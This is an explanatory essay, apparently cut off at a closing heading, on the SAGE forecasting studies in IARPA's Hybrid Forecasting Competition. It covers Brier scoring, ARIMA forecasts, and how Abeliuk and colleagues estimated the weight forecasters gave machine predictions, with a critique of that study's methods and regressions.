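# How machine forecasts influenced human forecasters: the SAGE studies

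## The SAGE platform and its two forecasting trials

SAGE, short for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events, was an online platform where members of the public made forecasts, such as the price of oil on a given day, the number of strong earthquakes in a month, or whether one country would attack another. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built it with partners at other universities and firms. On some questions, some of the forecasters could see a statistical model's prediction before they entered their own, which allowed the team to study whether people use machine forecasts and whether they use them well.

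The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) funded SAGE and set its rules. The HFC was a programme of IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. IARPA (2017) announced it in August of that year as an attempt to improve geopolitical forecasts by combining the strengths of people and machines. An earlier IARPA programme had already produced better methods for pooling many people's forecasts, and the HFC was meant to test whether machines could improve forecasts further. IARPA's summary page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists two main contractors, the USC institute and the firm Raytheon BBN, with the non-profit MITRE as a testing and evaluation partner. Research ended in May 2020, and the agency credits the programme with a 10 percent gain in accuracy over human-only systems. That figure describes whole systems, in which algorithms pool forecasts from many people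 and models. Such a system can improve even if every person using it ignores the model's forecasts, so the gain does not show how those forecasts influenced individuals.

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) made the most direct attempt to measure how much weight forecasters gave to machine forecasts. They compared people who saw only historical data for a question with people who also saw a machine forecast, and estimated the weight from the difference between the two groups.

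### One question as a forecaster met it

One example question was about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018. For each question of this sort, forecasters saw the text, a link to the source that would be used to settle it, and two to five answer options. For numerical questions, the options were non-overlapping ranges based on the quantity's past values. Forecasters gave each option a probability, making sure the total was 100%, and could revise their numbers while the question was open. Questions stayed open for 53 days on average. Forecasters were unpaid. They received a weekly email announcing new questions, and accurate forecasters were recognized on a leaderboard.

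The won is an example of how hard this can be. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *South Korean Won to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate*, a dollar bought 1,121.96 won on Thursday 28 June and 1,111.79 the next day. If the options were only five won wide, as they were in an earlier question with the same wording, a forecaster who picked the right option on Thursday could have been two options off by Friday.

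That earlier question also makes a good example for scoring, because its options and results are public. It comes from Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that hosted a practice season for the HFC, and it concerned the rate on 11 December 2017. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the South Korean Won to one U.S. Dollar* (2017) records the crowd's final probabilities and the outcome, 1,092.03 won, which fell in the third option. The HFC judged forecasts by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened:

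B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to option i, and oᵢ is 1 for the option that came true and 0 for the rest.

| Won per dollar | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1,085 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 1,085 to 1,090 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.1369 |
| More than 1,090, less than 1,095 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.1936 |
| 1,095 to 1,100 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| More than 1,100 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

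The total is 0.333. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores 2. Someone who had no idea and spread the probability evenly over the five options would have scored 0.8.

This plain formula ignores how far a wrong option is from the right one, which matters when the options are ordered. If the crowd had put its 37% on the lowest range and its 4% on the range next to the right one, its forecast would have been further from the truth, but the score would still have been 0.333. For ordered options the HFC therefore used a variant, which *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) sets out step by step. The variant splits the list of options in two at every possible place, adds up the probability on each side, calculates a Brier score for each split, and averages the scores. For the won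 question the four splits score 0.0032, 0.3362, 0.0018 and 0, which averages to 0.085. With the 37% and the 4% swapped, the average rises to 0.153. Scores can still range from 0 to 2, but they tend to be lower on ordered questions. The know-nothing forecast, for example, gets 0.2 here instead of 0.8. Abeliuk and colleagues then averaged the score over the days a question was open, so being right early counted for more than being right at the end.

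### How the machine made its forecast

Only some questions could have a machine forecast. The platform matched a question's wording to a database of historical series, such as interest rates, commodity prices and counts of violent events, and drew the series as a chart. In the first of the HFC's two trials, this worked for about a third of the questions. Questions about elections or military attacks usually had no such series. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) describes a substitute for these cases, a heat map of how often similar events had happened.

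Where a series existed, the standard model was ARIMA, for autoregressive integrated moving average. It knows nothing about Korea or central banks and projects a series of numbers from its own past values. If the series drifts, the method first replaces each value with its change from the value before, and repeats this if necessary. It then treats each entry w in the resulting series as a weighted sum of earlier entries and earlier errors:

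wₜ = c + φ₁wₜ₋₁ + … + φₚwₜ₋ₚ + eₜ + θ₁eₜ₋₁ + … + θ_q eₜ₋_q

In this equation, c is a constant, e is the model's error in predicting each entry, and the weights φ and θ are fitted to the data. An automatic procedure set the number of rounds of differencing and the number of past entries and errors to include, because the HFC's rules forbade experts from tuning a model to a particular question by hand.

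Running the equation forward to the date in the question gives a single best guess. To get probabilities, the team assumed that the model's errors were unrelated to one another and followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. The forecast for the date is then a bell curve centred on the best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve for the December question was centred at 1,090 won with a standard deviation of 5. The 95% band would run from about 1,080 to 1,100 won, and the area under the curve within each answer option's range would be that option's probability, in this case 16%, 34%, 34%, 14% and 2%.

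The machine forecast appeared on screen as a green line continuing the historical chart, with the band shaded green around it and the option probabilities alongside. The forecast changed when new data arrived. Forecasters could choose whether to use it, and Abeliuk and colleagues write that doing so was "not required or encouraged beyond the display of this plot".

### The two trials

IARPA tested its teams in two randomised tournaments. Beger and Ward, who built SAGE's time-series module, analysed the first. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reported on the second. Both trials used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, but to very different degrees.

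| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7 March to 7 September 2018 | April to November 2019 |
| Forecasters | Volunteers, joined by Mechanical Turk workers from 2 May | Paid Mechanical Turk workers |
| Questions | 156 analysed, 49 of them with a machine forecast | 398, of which 177 had a machine forecast |
| No-chart group | Volunteers and Turk workers | 538 people, on a separate platform |
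| Chart-only group | Volunteers only | 190 people |
| Machine-forecast group (chart plus forecast) | Volunteers and Turk workers | 158 people |
| Adjustable-model group | None | 199 people |

The first trial was designed so that comparing the no-chart group with the chart-only group would show the effect of a chart, and comparing the chart-only group with the machine-forecast group would show the effect of adding the forecast. Too few volunteers turned up regularly, so the organisers brought in Turk workers, but placed them only in the no-chart and machine-forecast groups. A raw comparison of the groups therefore mixes the effect of what forecasters saw with differences between volunteers and Turk workers. Analysing the volunteers separately removes this problem but leaves far fewer forecasts. Software faults are harder to correct for. Some charts showed wrong or outdated data, especially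 in the early months, and some machine forecasts were bad or missing as a result. Beger and Ward note that it is difficult to reconstruct afterwards who saw what.

By the second trial the team had a steadier, paid workforce. Each person earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of $50 to $200. The team randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. One group, new to this trial, could change the model type and the range of data it used, or adjust the model's forecast directly. The idea came from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, which had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can alter it. The no-chart group is the weak point of this design because HFC's evaluators ran it on a different website, so a gap between that group and the SAGE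 groups could come from the charts or from other differences between the sites. The comparison between the chart-only and machine-forecast groups does not have this problem.

The team made another change in the second trial by giving a random share of its forecasters about half an hour of training. The training covered how the models that produced the charted forecasts worked and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little.

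Abeliuk and colleagues do not name the trial behind their 2020 paper, but it was almost certainly the first. Their example question closed in June 2018, and their participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms, whereas the second trial ran in 2019 with paid workers. They also mention 126 questions that had no chart or machine forecast, which is closer to the first trial's 101 questions without a chart (Beger and Ward's count, from data that stop at 2 August) than to the second trial's 221. Only the length fits badly, because Abeliuk and colleagues call the tournament eight months long in one place and about seven in another, while Beger and Ward's dates for the first trial span six.

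If the first trial is the right one, there is less evidence than the size of the tournament suggests. Volunteers in the chart-only group made 973 forecasts up to 2 August on the 49 questions with a machine forecast, and those in the machine-forecast group made 1,119. That is around 20 forecasts per question in each group, spread over weeks in which the news and the machine's forecast kept changing.

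### Machines about as good as people

Abeliuk and colleagues describe the performance of humans and machines in SAGE as comparable, and say that the machine did worse on some questions. In most experiments on machine advice, by contrast, the machine outperforms the people it advises, so ignoring it is a mistake and more trust is always better.

In the first trial, the machine was about as accurate as the paid Turk workers and clearly less accurate than the volunteers. Its average Brier score was 0.39, against 0.32 for volunteers and 0.43 for Turk workers, but the human averages include questions on which the machine made no forecast. When Beger and Ward's figures are limited to the questions it did answer, and every forecast counts equally, the averages are about 0.28 for volunteers and 0.38 for Turk workers.

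ARIMA did better in the second trial. Benjamin and colleagues compared forecasts on 153 questions and found that ARIMA beat the average human forecast but did slightly worse than the best method for pooling forecasts from people who had seen no machine prediction. A few very bad machine forecasts, some of them caused by faulty data, accounted for part of that gap.

Although average scores were similar, scores on particular questions could differ widely. In the first trial, the machine scored 0.36 and volunteers 0.65 on questions about killings by the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, while on questions settled by FRED's financial data the machine scored 0.58 and volunteers 0.29. Each of these comparisons rests on only two questions, so they are weak evidence about which subjects suit a machine. The second trial gives firmer evidence that people and machine often did badly on different questions,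 because the scores of the best machine model and of the pooled human forecasts had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions. A volunteer in the first trial who always copied the machine would have lost accuracy on average, so forecasters had to work out which of its forecasts to believe in order to gain from it.

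## How the 2020 study measured the machine's influence

Experiments on advice usually record what people think both before and after they receive it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets of this kind, covering 17,296 people. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an estimate from another person or an algorithm, and then has a chance to revise. The weight of the advice is the share of the gap that the person closes:

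weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 55% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

People in SAGE's machine-forecast group saw the machine's forecast before they entered their own, so SAGE has no record of what they thought beforehand. To measure the machine's influence, Abeliuk and colleagues had to estimate what these people would have predicted without seeing its forecast.

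### The weighted average

They started from a simple rule for how a person combines a belief with a machine forecast:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

Here x is the prior, the probability the person would have given without seeing the machine's forecast, m is the machine's probability, and y is the probability the person enters. An α of 1 means the person ignored the machine, and an α of 0 means the person copied it. With a prior of 0.40, a machine forecast of 0.70 and an α of 0.86, the person enters 0.86 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.442. The person has moved 0.042 of the 0.30 between the prior and the machine's forecast, or 14%. This fraction, 1 − α, is the same quantity as the weight of advice in a before-and-after experiment.

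The rule comes from a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people in a network repeatedly replace their opinions with an average of their neighbours' opinions. Abeliuk and colleagues use a single step of the model and treat the machine as a neighbour whose forecast does not depend on anyone else's. They considered Bayesian updating, which would weight each piece of information by its reliability, but doubted that people do anything so complicated. They cite experiments in which DeGroot's averaging describes people's behaviour reasonably well.

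### Borrowing priors from the chart-only group

The rule requires a value for x. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the chart-only group's forecasts can stand in for the machine-forecast group's priors. This works only for the groups as a whole, since individuals in one group have no match in the other.

On the question about the Korean won, for example, the two groups gave similar probabilities in an early time window to the option that proved correct. Later, the chart-only group moved towards that option, while the people who could see the machine's forecast stayed closer to the machine's probability. The method treats this difference as the machine's influence, which was harmful here.

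To keep the estimation manageable, Abeliuk and colleagues reduced every question to two outcomes, the option that came true and everything else. They then assumed that priors follow a bell curve, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ taken from the chart-only group. If everyone moves the same share of the way to the machine, two things happen to this curve. Suppose that three people have priors of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, the machine's forecast is 0.70, and α is 0.86. They enter about 0.27, 0.44 and 0.61. Their average has moved towards the machine, and the gaps between them have shrunk from 0.20 to 0.17. In general, the forecasts of the machine-forecast group should follow a bell curve with

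mean = αμ + (1 − α)m

standard deviation = ασ

A bell curve fits probabilities only roughly, because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. With a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.27, about the spread in the SAGE data, 8% of the curve lies outside those limits. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest later work could use the Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of probabilities that add up to 1.

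The last step is maximum likelihood estimation, in which a computer searches for the value of α that makes the forecasts people entered most probable. In an invented example, the chart-only group has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the machine's forecast is 0.70, and four people who saw it entered 0.25, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. Their mean is 0.45, and that shift alone suggests an α of 0.83. Their standard deviation is 64% of the chart-only group's, which alone suggests an α of 0.64. The maximum likelihood estimate uses both the mean and the spread, and comes out at 0.75.

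Priors and machine forecasts both changed as news and data came in, so Abeliuk and colleagues estimated α separately for each day of each question, using the forecasts in a rolling window. In their main results, the window was a week or a quarter of the question's duration, whichever was longer. For a question of average length, that was about 13 days. They dropped windows with fewer than four forecasts in either group. They reached the same conclusions using only weekly windows or only quarter-length ones.

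Abeliuk and colleagues also accounted for skill, because good forecasters may start from different priors than poor ones, and comparing the two would confuse skill with the machine's influence. Both groups had also answered the 126 questions that came without a chart or machine forecast, most of which had unordered options. The researchers used accuracy on these questions to divide people into a high-skill half and a low-skill half, then estimated a separate prior for each half from the chart-only group. A person's skill rating therefore could not depend on how well they used a machine forecast.

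### An average weight of 0.86

The average α was 0.86, so people moved on average about 14% of the way from their own view to the machine's. Most estimates of α were close to 1.

The spread of the forecasts offers a check on this number. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the model predicts that the machine-forecast group's variance will be α² times the chart-only group's. Abeliuk and colleagues report average variances of 0.073 and 0.052. Their ratio is 0.71, which gives an α of 0.84, close to 0.86. The paper appears to have swapped the group labels. It assigns the larger variance to the machine-forecast group, which would mean that seeing the machine's forecast made people's forecasts more spread out, but the same passage describes a fall in variance under the machine's influence, and the model allows only a fall.

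The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since the maximum likelihood estimate already draws on the spread. It is more useful as a check on the calculation, because the paper's likelihood formula appears to contain a mistake. When the variance of a bell curve shrinks by a factor of α², the formula for a forecast of k probabilities should have α^(2k) under the square root in its denominator. The paper has α^k, and the journal's typeset version of Abeliuk and colleagues has the same formula and the same variance labels. A misprint alone would not affect the estimates, but if the computer code contained the same error, a narrow spread would count for less as a sign of influence, and the estimates of α would be too high. In the invented case above, the error would raise α from 0.75 to about 0.85. The figure of 0.84 from the variances does not depend on the likelihood formula, so the match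 makes a large error of this kind in the average seem unlikely.

### Is 14% too little?

A weight of 14% is low compared with the results of advice experiments. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 39%, and 32% even when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice. Study design may explain some of the difference. In an advice experiment, participants see the advice between two estimates and are unlikely to overlook it, whereas a SAGE forecaster could scroll past the chart. Researchers running advice experiments also usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises their averages. In SAGE, people who moved away from the machine's forecast would partly cancel out people who moved towards it.

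Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight, on the principle that averaging imperfect estimates reduces error. Whether that applies to SAGE depends on how accurate the machine was and how far its mistakes overlapped with people's. Abeliuk and colleagues do not calculate a best weight, but a textbook formula gives one. Suppose that the person and the machine both make unbiased errors, with variances V_person and V_machine, and that these errors are uncorrelated. The combined forecast then has an expected squared error of

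α² V_person + (1 − α)² V_machine

which is smallest when

α = V_machine / (V_person + V_machine)

If the person and the machine are equally accurate, the best α is 0.5. An α of 0.86 is best only if the machine's squared error is about six times the person's.

The errors are probably correlated here, though, because the person and the machine used the same historical data and a sudden event would make both forecasts less accurate. A correlation of ρ adds 2α(1 − α)ρ√(V_person × V_machine) to the expected squared error, which makes a less accurate machine less useful. The table gives the result for three correlations. Its last column assumes that the machine's squared error is 1.4 times the person's, roughly the ratio of the machine's average Brier score to the volunteers' in the first trial on questions that the machine answered.

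| Correlation of errors | Machine's squared error, as a multiple of the person's, at which α = 0.86 is best | Best α if the multiple is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.89 |

So the forecasters' caution was about right if their errors had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the machine's, and excessive if the correlation was much lower. Nobody has published that correlation. The figure of 0.3 from the second trial is only indirect evidence, because it compares scores instead of errors and concerns pooled forecasts and a different machine model, but it suggests that people and machines tended to do badly on fairly different questions. I think 14% was too low, though by less than a comparison with 50% implies. If the person and the machine are equally accurate, even a 14% weight on the machine achieves 48% of the largest possible reduction in squared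 error, whatever the correlation.

Abeliuk and colleagues are more favourable to the forecasters, arguing that people should rely heavily on their own priors unless they have good reason to think the machine will outperform humans. But under the formula, a machine that is only as good as the person should still get half the weight, as long as the two do not make identical errors.

The best weight also changes from one forecast to the next, which an average benchmark doesn't capture. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the best possible answer for each trial. In their experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, said how confident they were, and then saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers. People gave too much weight to their own judgements, even when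 told how accurate they and the adviser were, and they lost the most when the adviser was good. The same calculation is impossible for SAGE, which recorded neither first answers nor confidence separately from the final forecast.

### Where the estimate could mislead

Abeliuk and colleagues often describe the machine's weight as trust, but they acknowledge that an α near 1 has more than one explanation. A person may distrust the machine, or may think well of it but be more confident in their own view. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people discount advice both because they are confident in their first decision and because they lack trust in the advice. On SAGE, some people may not have looked at the forecast. The paper's title uses the broader term "influence", which includes all of these cases.

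The average also hides differences between people. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three sets of advice experiments and found three clusters of responses, in which people ignored the advice, copied it, or settled somewhere in between. An average weight of 14% could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in seven copied the machine and the rest ignored it. If 14% of forecasters had copied the machine and nobody else had moved, the variance would have fallen by at most 14%, from 0.073 to 0.063. It fell by 29%, which is evidence against this extreme case. Still, Abeliuk and colleagues present their model as a description of how a population's opinion changes, and it cannot show how any one forecaster used the machine.

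Estimates for single time windows are unreliable even as descriptions of a group. If the 2020 paper does use the first trial, each group made around 20 forecasts per question, or about five in a window covering a quarter of the question's life, and dividing people by skill leaves even fewer. With five forecasts and the spread seen in the machine-forecast group, the group's average has a standard error of about 0.10. An error of that size changes the α implied by the shift by about 0.33 when the machine's forecast is 0.30 away from the prior, and by about 1 when it is 0.10 away, which is the difference between ignoring the machine and copying it. If the prior and the machine's forecast are equal, the average contains no information about α, and the estimate depends only on the spread. Reducing each question to two outcomes makes such ties more common. For example, a person who expects the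 won to rise and a machine that projects a fall count as agreeing if both give the same probability to the middle option that came true. Averaging over many windows reduces this noise, but neighbouring windows share many of their forecasts, so they are not independent evidence.

The method also assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the machine forecast. In the example with a prior of 0.40, suppose that the people who saw the machine's forecast would have said 0.45 without it. Their final answer of 0.442 would then mean that they had moved slightly away from the machine's forecast, and the apparent weight of 14% would come entirely from the difference of five percentage points between the groups. Chance differences like this should largely cancel out over many questions, but a lasting difference would not. If one group was more cautious by temperament, for instance, its forecasts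 would be less spread out, and this would appear in the model as influence. Random assignment makes such a difference less likely, and Abeliuk and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how quickly people dropped out. But volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so the people who forecast in a given window were not a random sample of either group.

Finally, people came back to the same question over several weeks. Someone who moved towards the machine's forecast in the first week carried that change into the second, when the forecast on the screen might have been different. The chart-only group had never seen a machine forecast, so comparing the groups measures the influence of every machine forecast shown up to that point. The equation attributes all of that influence to the current forecast.

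## When forecasters followed the machine and when they ignored it

The average weight was 14%, but it may have varied widely between situations. To find out which circumstances were associated with more influence, Abeliuk and colleagues ran a linear regression on 526 estimates of α, each for one skill level on one question in one time window. The regression predicts α as a starting value plus or minus an adjustment for each feature of the situation.

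| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | Weight on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill forecasters (starting value) | 0.848 | 0.015 | 15% |
| Low-skill forecasters (starting value) | 0.932 | 0.015 | 7% |
| More helpful machine forecast | −0.031 | 0.010 | More |
| Better machine track record | −0.021 | 0.009 | More |
| Confirming forecast | −0.058 | 0.017 | More |
| Greater distance between prior and machine | −0.060 | 0.008 | More |
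| Harder question | +0.021 | 0.012 | Less, on weak evidence |
| More uncertain question | −0.011 | 0.010 | No clear effect |

The starting values give α when the machine's forecast is not confirming and all other features are average. The other coefficients show how much α changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation or, for confirming forecasts, when the forecast is confirming rather than not. A negative coefficient means more weight on the machine. For example, when a low-skill group sees a confirming forecast that is one standard deviation more helpful than average, the predicted α is 0.932 − 0.058 − 0.031 = 0.843, a weight of about 16% on the machine.

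Together, these features explain about 17% of the variation in α. Much of the rest is probably noise, given how few forecasts went into each estimate. The observations also overlap, because they probably come from fewer than fifty questions and neighbouring time windows share forecasts. Abeliuk and colleagues report no correction for this, so their standard errors are probably too small. That matters most for the result on difficulty, which is already borderline.

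### Did skilled forecasters know when to listen?

The more accurate half of the forecasters gave the machine about twice as much weight as the less accurate half. By contrast, in one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result. These results could both be true, because professionals are not necessarily accurate forecasters, and Abeliuk and colleagues defined skill by people's scores on other questions, regardless of job or experience.

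Giving machine forecasts more weight helps only if forecasters give it to the right ones. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness separately for each half, and the coefficient was −0.046 for high-skill forecasters and −0.015 for low-skill forecasters. Only the first was statistically significant. They conclude that the better forecasters were "approximately 4 times" savvier, although the ratio of the two coefficients is about 3.

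Even that ratio is uncertain. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.013, so if the two estimates are roughly independent, the 0.031 gap between them has a standard error of about 0.018. That gap is too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The evidence that high-skill forecasters gave more weight to helpful forecasts is therefore good, but the evidence that they did this more than everyone else is only suggestive.

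The effect was also modest, and forecasters did not switch between copying the machine and ignoring it. When the machine's helpfulness was one standard deviation above average, high-skill forecasters gave its forecasts a weight of about 20%, compared with about 11% when it was one standard deviation below. For low-skill forecasters, the corresponding weights were 8.5% and 5.5%.

Helpfulness is the share of chart-only forecasters whom the machine beat, which nobody can know until the question closes. Forecasters could only respond to clues, such as how steady the historical series looked or whether there was news that the model could not take into account. Their apparent talent for spotting good machine forecasts could also come from a small difference in ability between the groups. Suppose that, without any help, the high-skill people in the machine-forecast group would have given the correct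 option 54%, compared with 50% in the chart-only group. They would then seem to have moved 13% of the way towards the machine's forecast when it gave the correct option 80%, and away from it when it gave 20%. With so few volunteers, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Abeliuk and colleagues also note that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Recognising good machine forecasts may make people more accurate, or the most engaged people may be better both at recognising them and at forecasting.

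The machine's track record, its average score on questions that had already closed, had a smaller effect. Abeliuk and colleagues take this to mean that people trusted the machine less after seeing it do badly, which would fit the research on algorithm aversion. However, other things changed along with the track record as the tournament went on. For example, the faulty charts in the first trial's early months could have both lowered the machine's scores and put people off using it, even if they didn't remember how earlier forecasts had turned out. The regression controls for how far a question was through its life, but not for the date.

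### Forecasts that confirmed what people thought

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. To test for it, Abeliuk and colleagues needed a rule for when a machine forecast supports a prior. Their rule starts from x, the nearest forecast that puts 100% on a single option. If p is the prior and m the machine's forecast, the machine confirms the prior when

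‖x − m‖ ≤ ‖x − p‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. With two options and a prior of 70% on the first, x is 100% on the first option, and the prior's distance from it is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. A machine forecast of 80% has a distance of 0.28, so it confirms the prior. A forecast of 60% has a distance of 0.57, so it does not, although it favours the same option and is just as close to the prior. The rule puts 60% in the same category as 5%.

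Forecasters gave more weight to machine forecasts that confirmed their view, and the gap was larger in the low-skill half. When the machine forecast was an average distance from the forecaster's prior, low-skill forecasters gave it a weight of 13% if it confirmed their view and 6% if it did not. High-skill forecasters gave it 20% and 16%, so they gave more weight to a non-confirming forecast than low-skill forecasters gave to a confirming one. Abeliuk and colleagues describe the effect of confirmation as almost twice as large for the low-skill half (−0.076 against −0.044), but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.023, so the difference between the halves could easily be due to chance.

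The rule does not separate agreement from confidence. In the example, the 80% and 60% forecasts both favor the same option as the prior and differ only in confidence. If people find confident forecasts more persuasive, they will give more weight to confirming forecasts even if they don't care about having their beliefs confirmed.

According to its list of variables, the team applied the rule by comparing the machine's forecast with the average forecast of the machine-forecast group, not with the group's prior. This usually makes no difference, because the average should lie between the prior and the machine's forecast, but it can matter near 50%. Suppose a group has a prior of 45% and the machine's forecast is 85%. The machine contradicts the group, which leans towards the other option. If people give the machine a weight of 10%, their average becomes 49% and the forecast still counts as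 contradicting them. If they give it 14%, their average becomes 50.6% and the same forecast counts as confirming. In such cases, the machine's influence determines whether its forecast counts as confirming or contradicting, whereas the theory says that this should determine the influence. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were.

### Did people dismiss a machine that disagreed?

Abeliuk told USC's Viterbi School of Engineering in March 2021 that forecasters "readily dismissed the model prediction when it disagreed with their pre-existing beliefs". Forecasters gave low weight to forecasts that did not confirm their prior, which partly supports this. But the coefficient for distance is negative, which means that people gave more weight to the machine when it was further from their prior. The published paper is also inconsistent on this point, since its introduction describes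 earlier research in which influence declines with distance as "consistent with our findings".

Greater distance lowers α whether or not the machine's forecast confirms the prior. In the version of the regression that separates the two cases, an extra standard deviation of distance lowers α by 0.037 when the forecast does not confirm the prior and by 0.094 when it does. (A confirming forecast can be distant if the prior is near 50% and the forecast is near 0% or 100%.) People therefore paid most attention to the machine when it gave the option they already favoured a much higher probability than they had, but they did not become more dismissive as disagreement grew.

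One possible reason is that people have little cause to change their forecast when the machine's is already close to it. In earlier experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people estimating distances between European capitals discounted advice that was too similar to their own estimate or too different from it. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data and traced the low weight on similar advice to people declining it outright. If SAGE forecasters behaved the same way, and the machine's forecasts were rarely very far from theirs, a straight-line regression would show this rise in weight as the gap between the forecasts grew.

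The measure of distance is also ambiguous. It averages the gaps between the machine's forecast and each chart-only forecaster's, so it is large when people disagree with one another. If half of them say 20% and half say 80%, a machine forecast of 50% matches their average but is 30 points from every individual forecast. Some of the effect of distance may therefore come from disagreement among people rather than from a gap between the machine's forecast and a view they shared.

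Abeliuk and colleagues call a coefficient meaningful if it is larger than about 0.04, half the gap between the two skill levels. The coefficients for confirming forecasts and distance both exceed this threshold, and the paper counts both as signs of confirmation bias. But giving more weight to distant forecasts is hardly evidence of that bias. The coefficient for confirming forecasts also looks large partly because it measures the full change from a non-confirming forecast to a confirming one. If about half the forecasts were confirming, as the averages suggest, that change is two standard deviations. The effect per standard deviation is then 0.029, about the same as the 0.031 for helpfulness.

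### Difficult and uncertain questions

Abeliuk and colleagues found that people gave the machine's advice slightly less weight on harder questions (the regression coefficient for difficulty is positive). They had predicted this and report it in their results, but in their discussion they write the opposite, that people used the advice only in certain situations, "when the task is difficult".

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, did find that people relied more on algorithms when tasks were difficult. In three experiments, they asked 1,500 people to guess how many people were in a photograph, showed them advice, and let them guess again. They labeled the advice as either an algorithm's estimate or a crowd's average guess, though the numbers were the same. In the first experiment, participants gave both kinds of advice 8 to 15 percentage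 points more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones, depending on the statistical controls. In all three experiments, the algorithm label increased the weight by about 4 points more on hard pictures than on easy ones.

The two studies define difficulty differently. People can see that a photograph of a large crowd is hard to count, and Bogert and colleagues confirmed that participants were slower and less confident with the hard pictures. SAGE measured difficulty by the chart-only group's average Brier score, which depends on the outcome. A question that everyone got confidently wrong therefore counts as very difficult, even though it would have felt easy at the time, and confident people have little reason to consult a machine.

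Uncertainty, measured by how widely the chart-only group's forecasts varied, is probably closer to the difficulty that people could feel. Abeliuk and colleagues used it to test for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. They expected people to anchor on the machine's forecast, but less so on uncertain questions. The coefficient was slightly negative, meaning that the machine's forecast had more influence on uncertain questions, as Bogert found. But it was not significant in the main regression and only borderline in one of the extended versions, so SAGE provides little evidence for or against anchoring. They also write that better forecasters were more sensitive to uncertainty, but the coefficients for the two halves, −0.011 and −0.003, are both smaller than their standard errors.

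### What these habits cost in accuracy

A habit can clearly affect weights but do little harm to accuracy, so Abeliuk and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate each habit's effect on accuracy. For each question and time window, they used the regression to predict α, combined the chart-only group's prior with the machine's forecast at that weight, and scored the result. They then changed one coefficient at a time and calculated the change in the Brier score. They did this separately for good machine forecasts, which beat more than half of the chart-only group, and for poor ones.

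Changing the response to machine forecasts that confirmed the group's view made little difference to accuracy, and most of the harm came from poor machine forecasts. For example, if a group gives the correct one of two options 70% and the machine gives it 80%, the machine's forecast confirms the group's view and is more accurate, so extra weight on it helps. If the group gives the correct option only 30% and the machine gives it 20%, extra weight on the confirming forecast makes the group's mistake worse. The effect is small in both cases because the extra weight is small. Putting six percentage points more weight on a machine forecast 10 points away moves the group's forecast by only 0.6 of a point.

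Greater general trust in the machine improved accuracy when the machine was good and reduced it when the machine was poor, and the losses were larger. The Brier score squares errors, which can produce this imbalance. Suppose the prior gives the correct option 60%, a good machine gives it 80% and a poor one 40%. If the weight on the machine rises from 14% to 50%, the score improves from 0.277 to 0.180 with the good machine and worsens from 0.366 to 0.500 with the poor one. When trust was based on the machine's track record, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

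Responding more strongly to helpfulness was the change that helped in the simulation. This is almost true by definition, since it means giving the machine more weight when it turns out to be better than most people. The simulation shows that this ability would be useful, but not that anyone could learn it. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest telling forecasters how well the machine is likely to do on a given question, based on its data source and format, and training them to judge this for themselves. They also recommend encouraging people to do more research before they forecast, because poor priors are harder to correct than poor use of the machine.

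All of these results assume that people average their priors with the machine's forecast as the model describes. They are calculations of what would happen if forecasters changed their habits, and no group tried the alternatives.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

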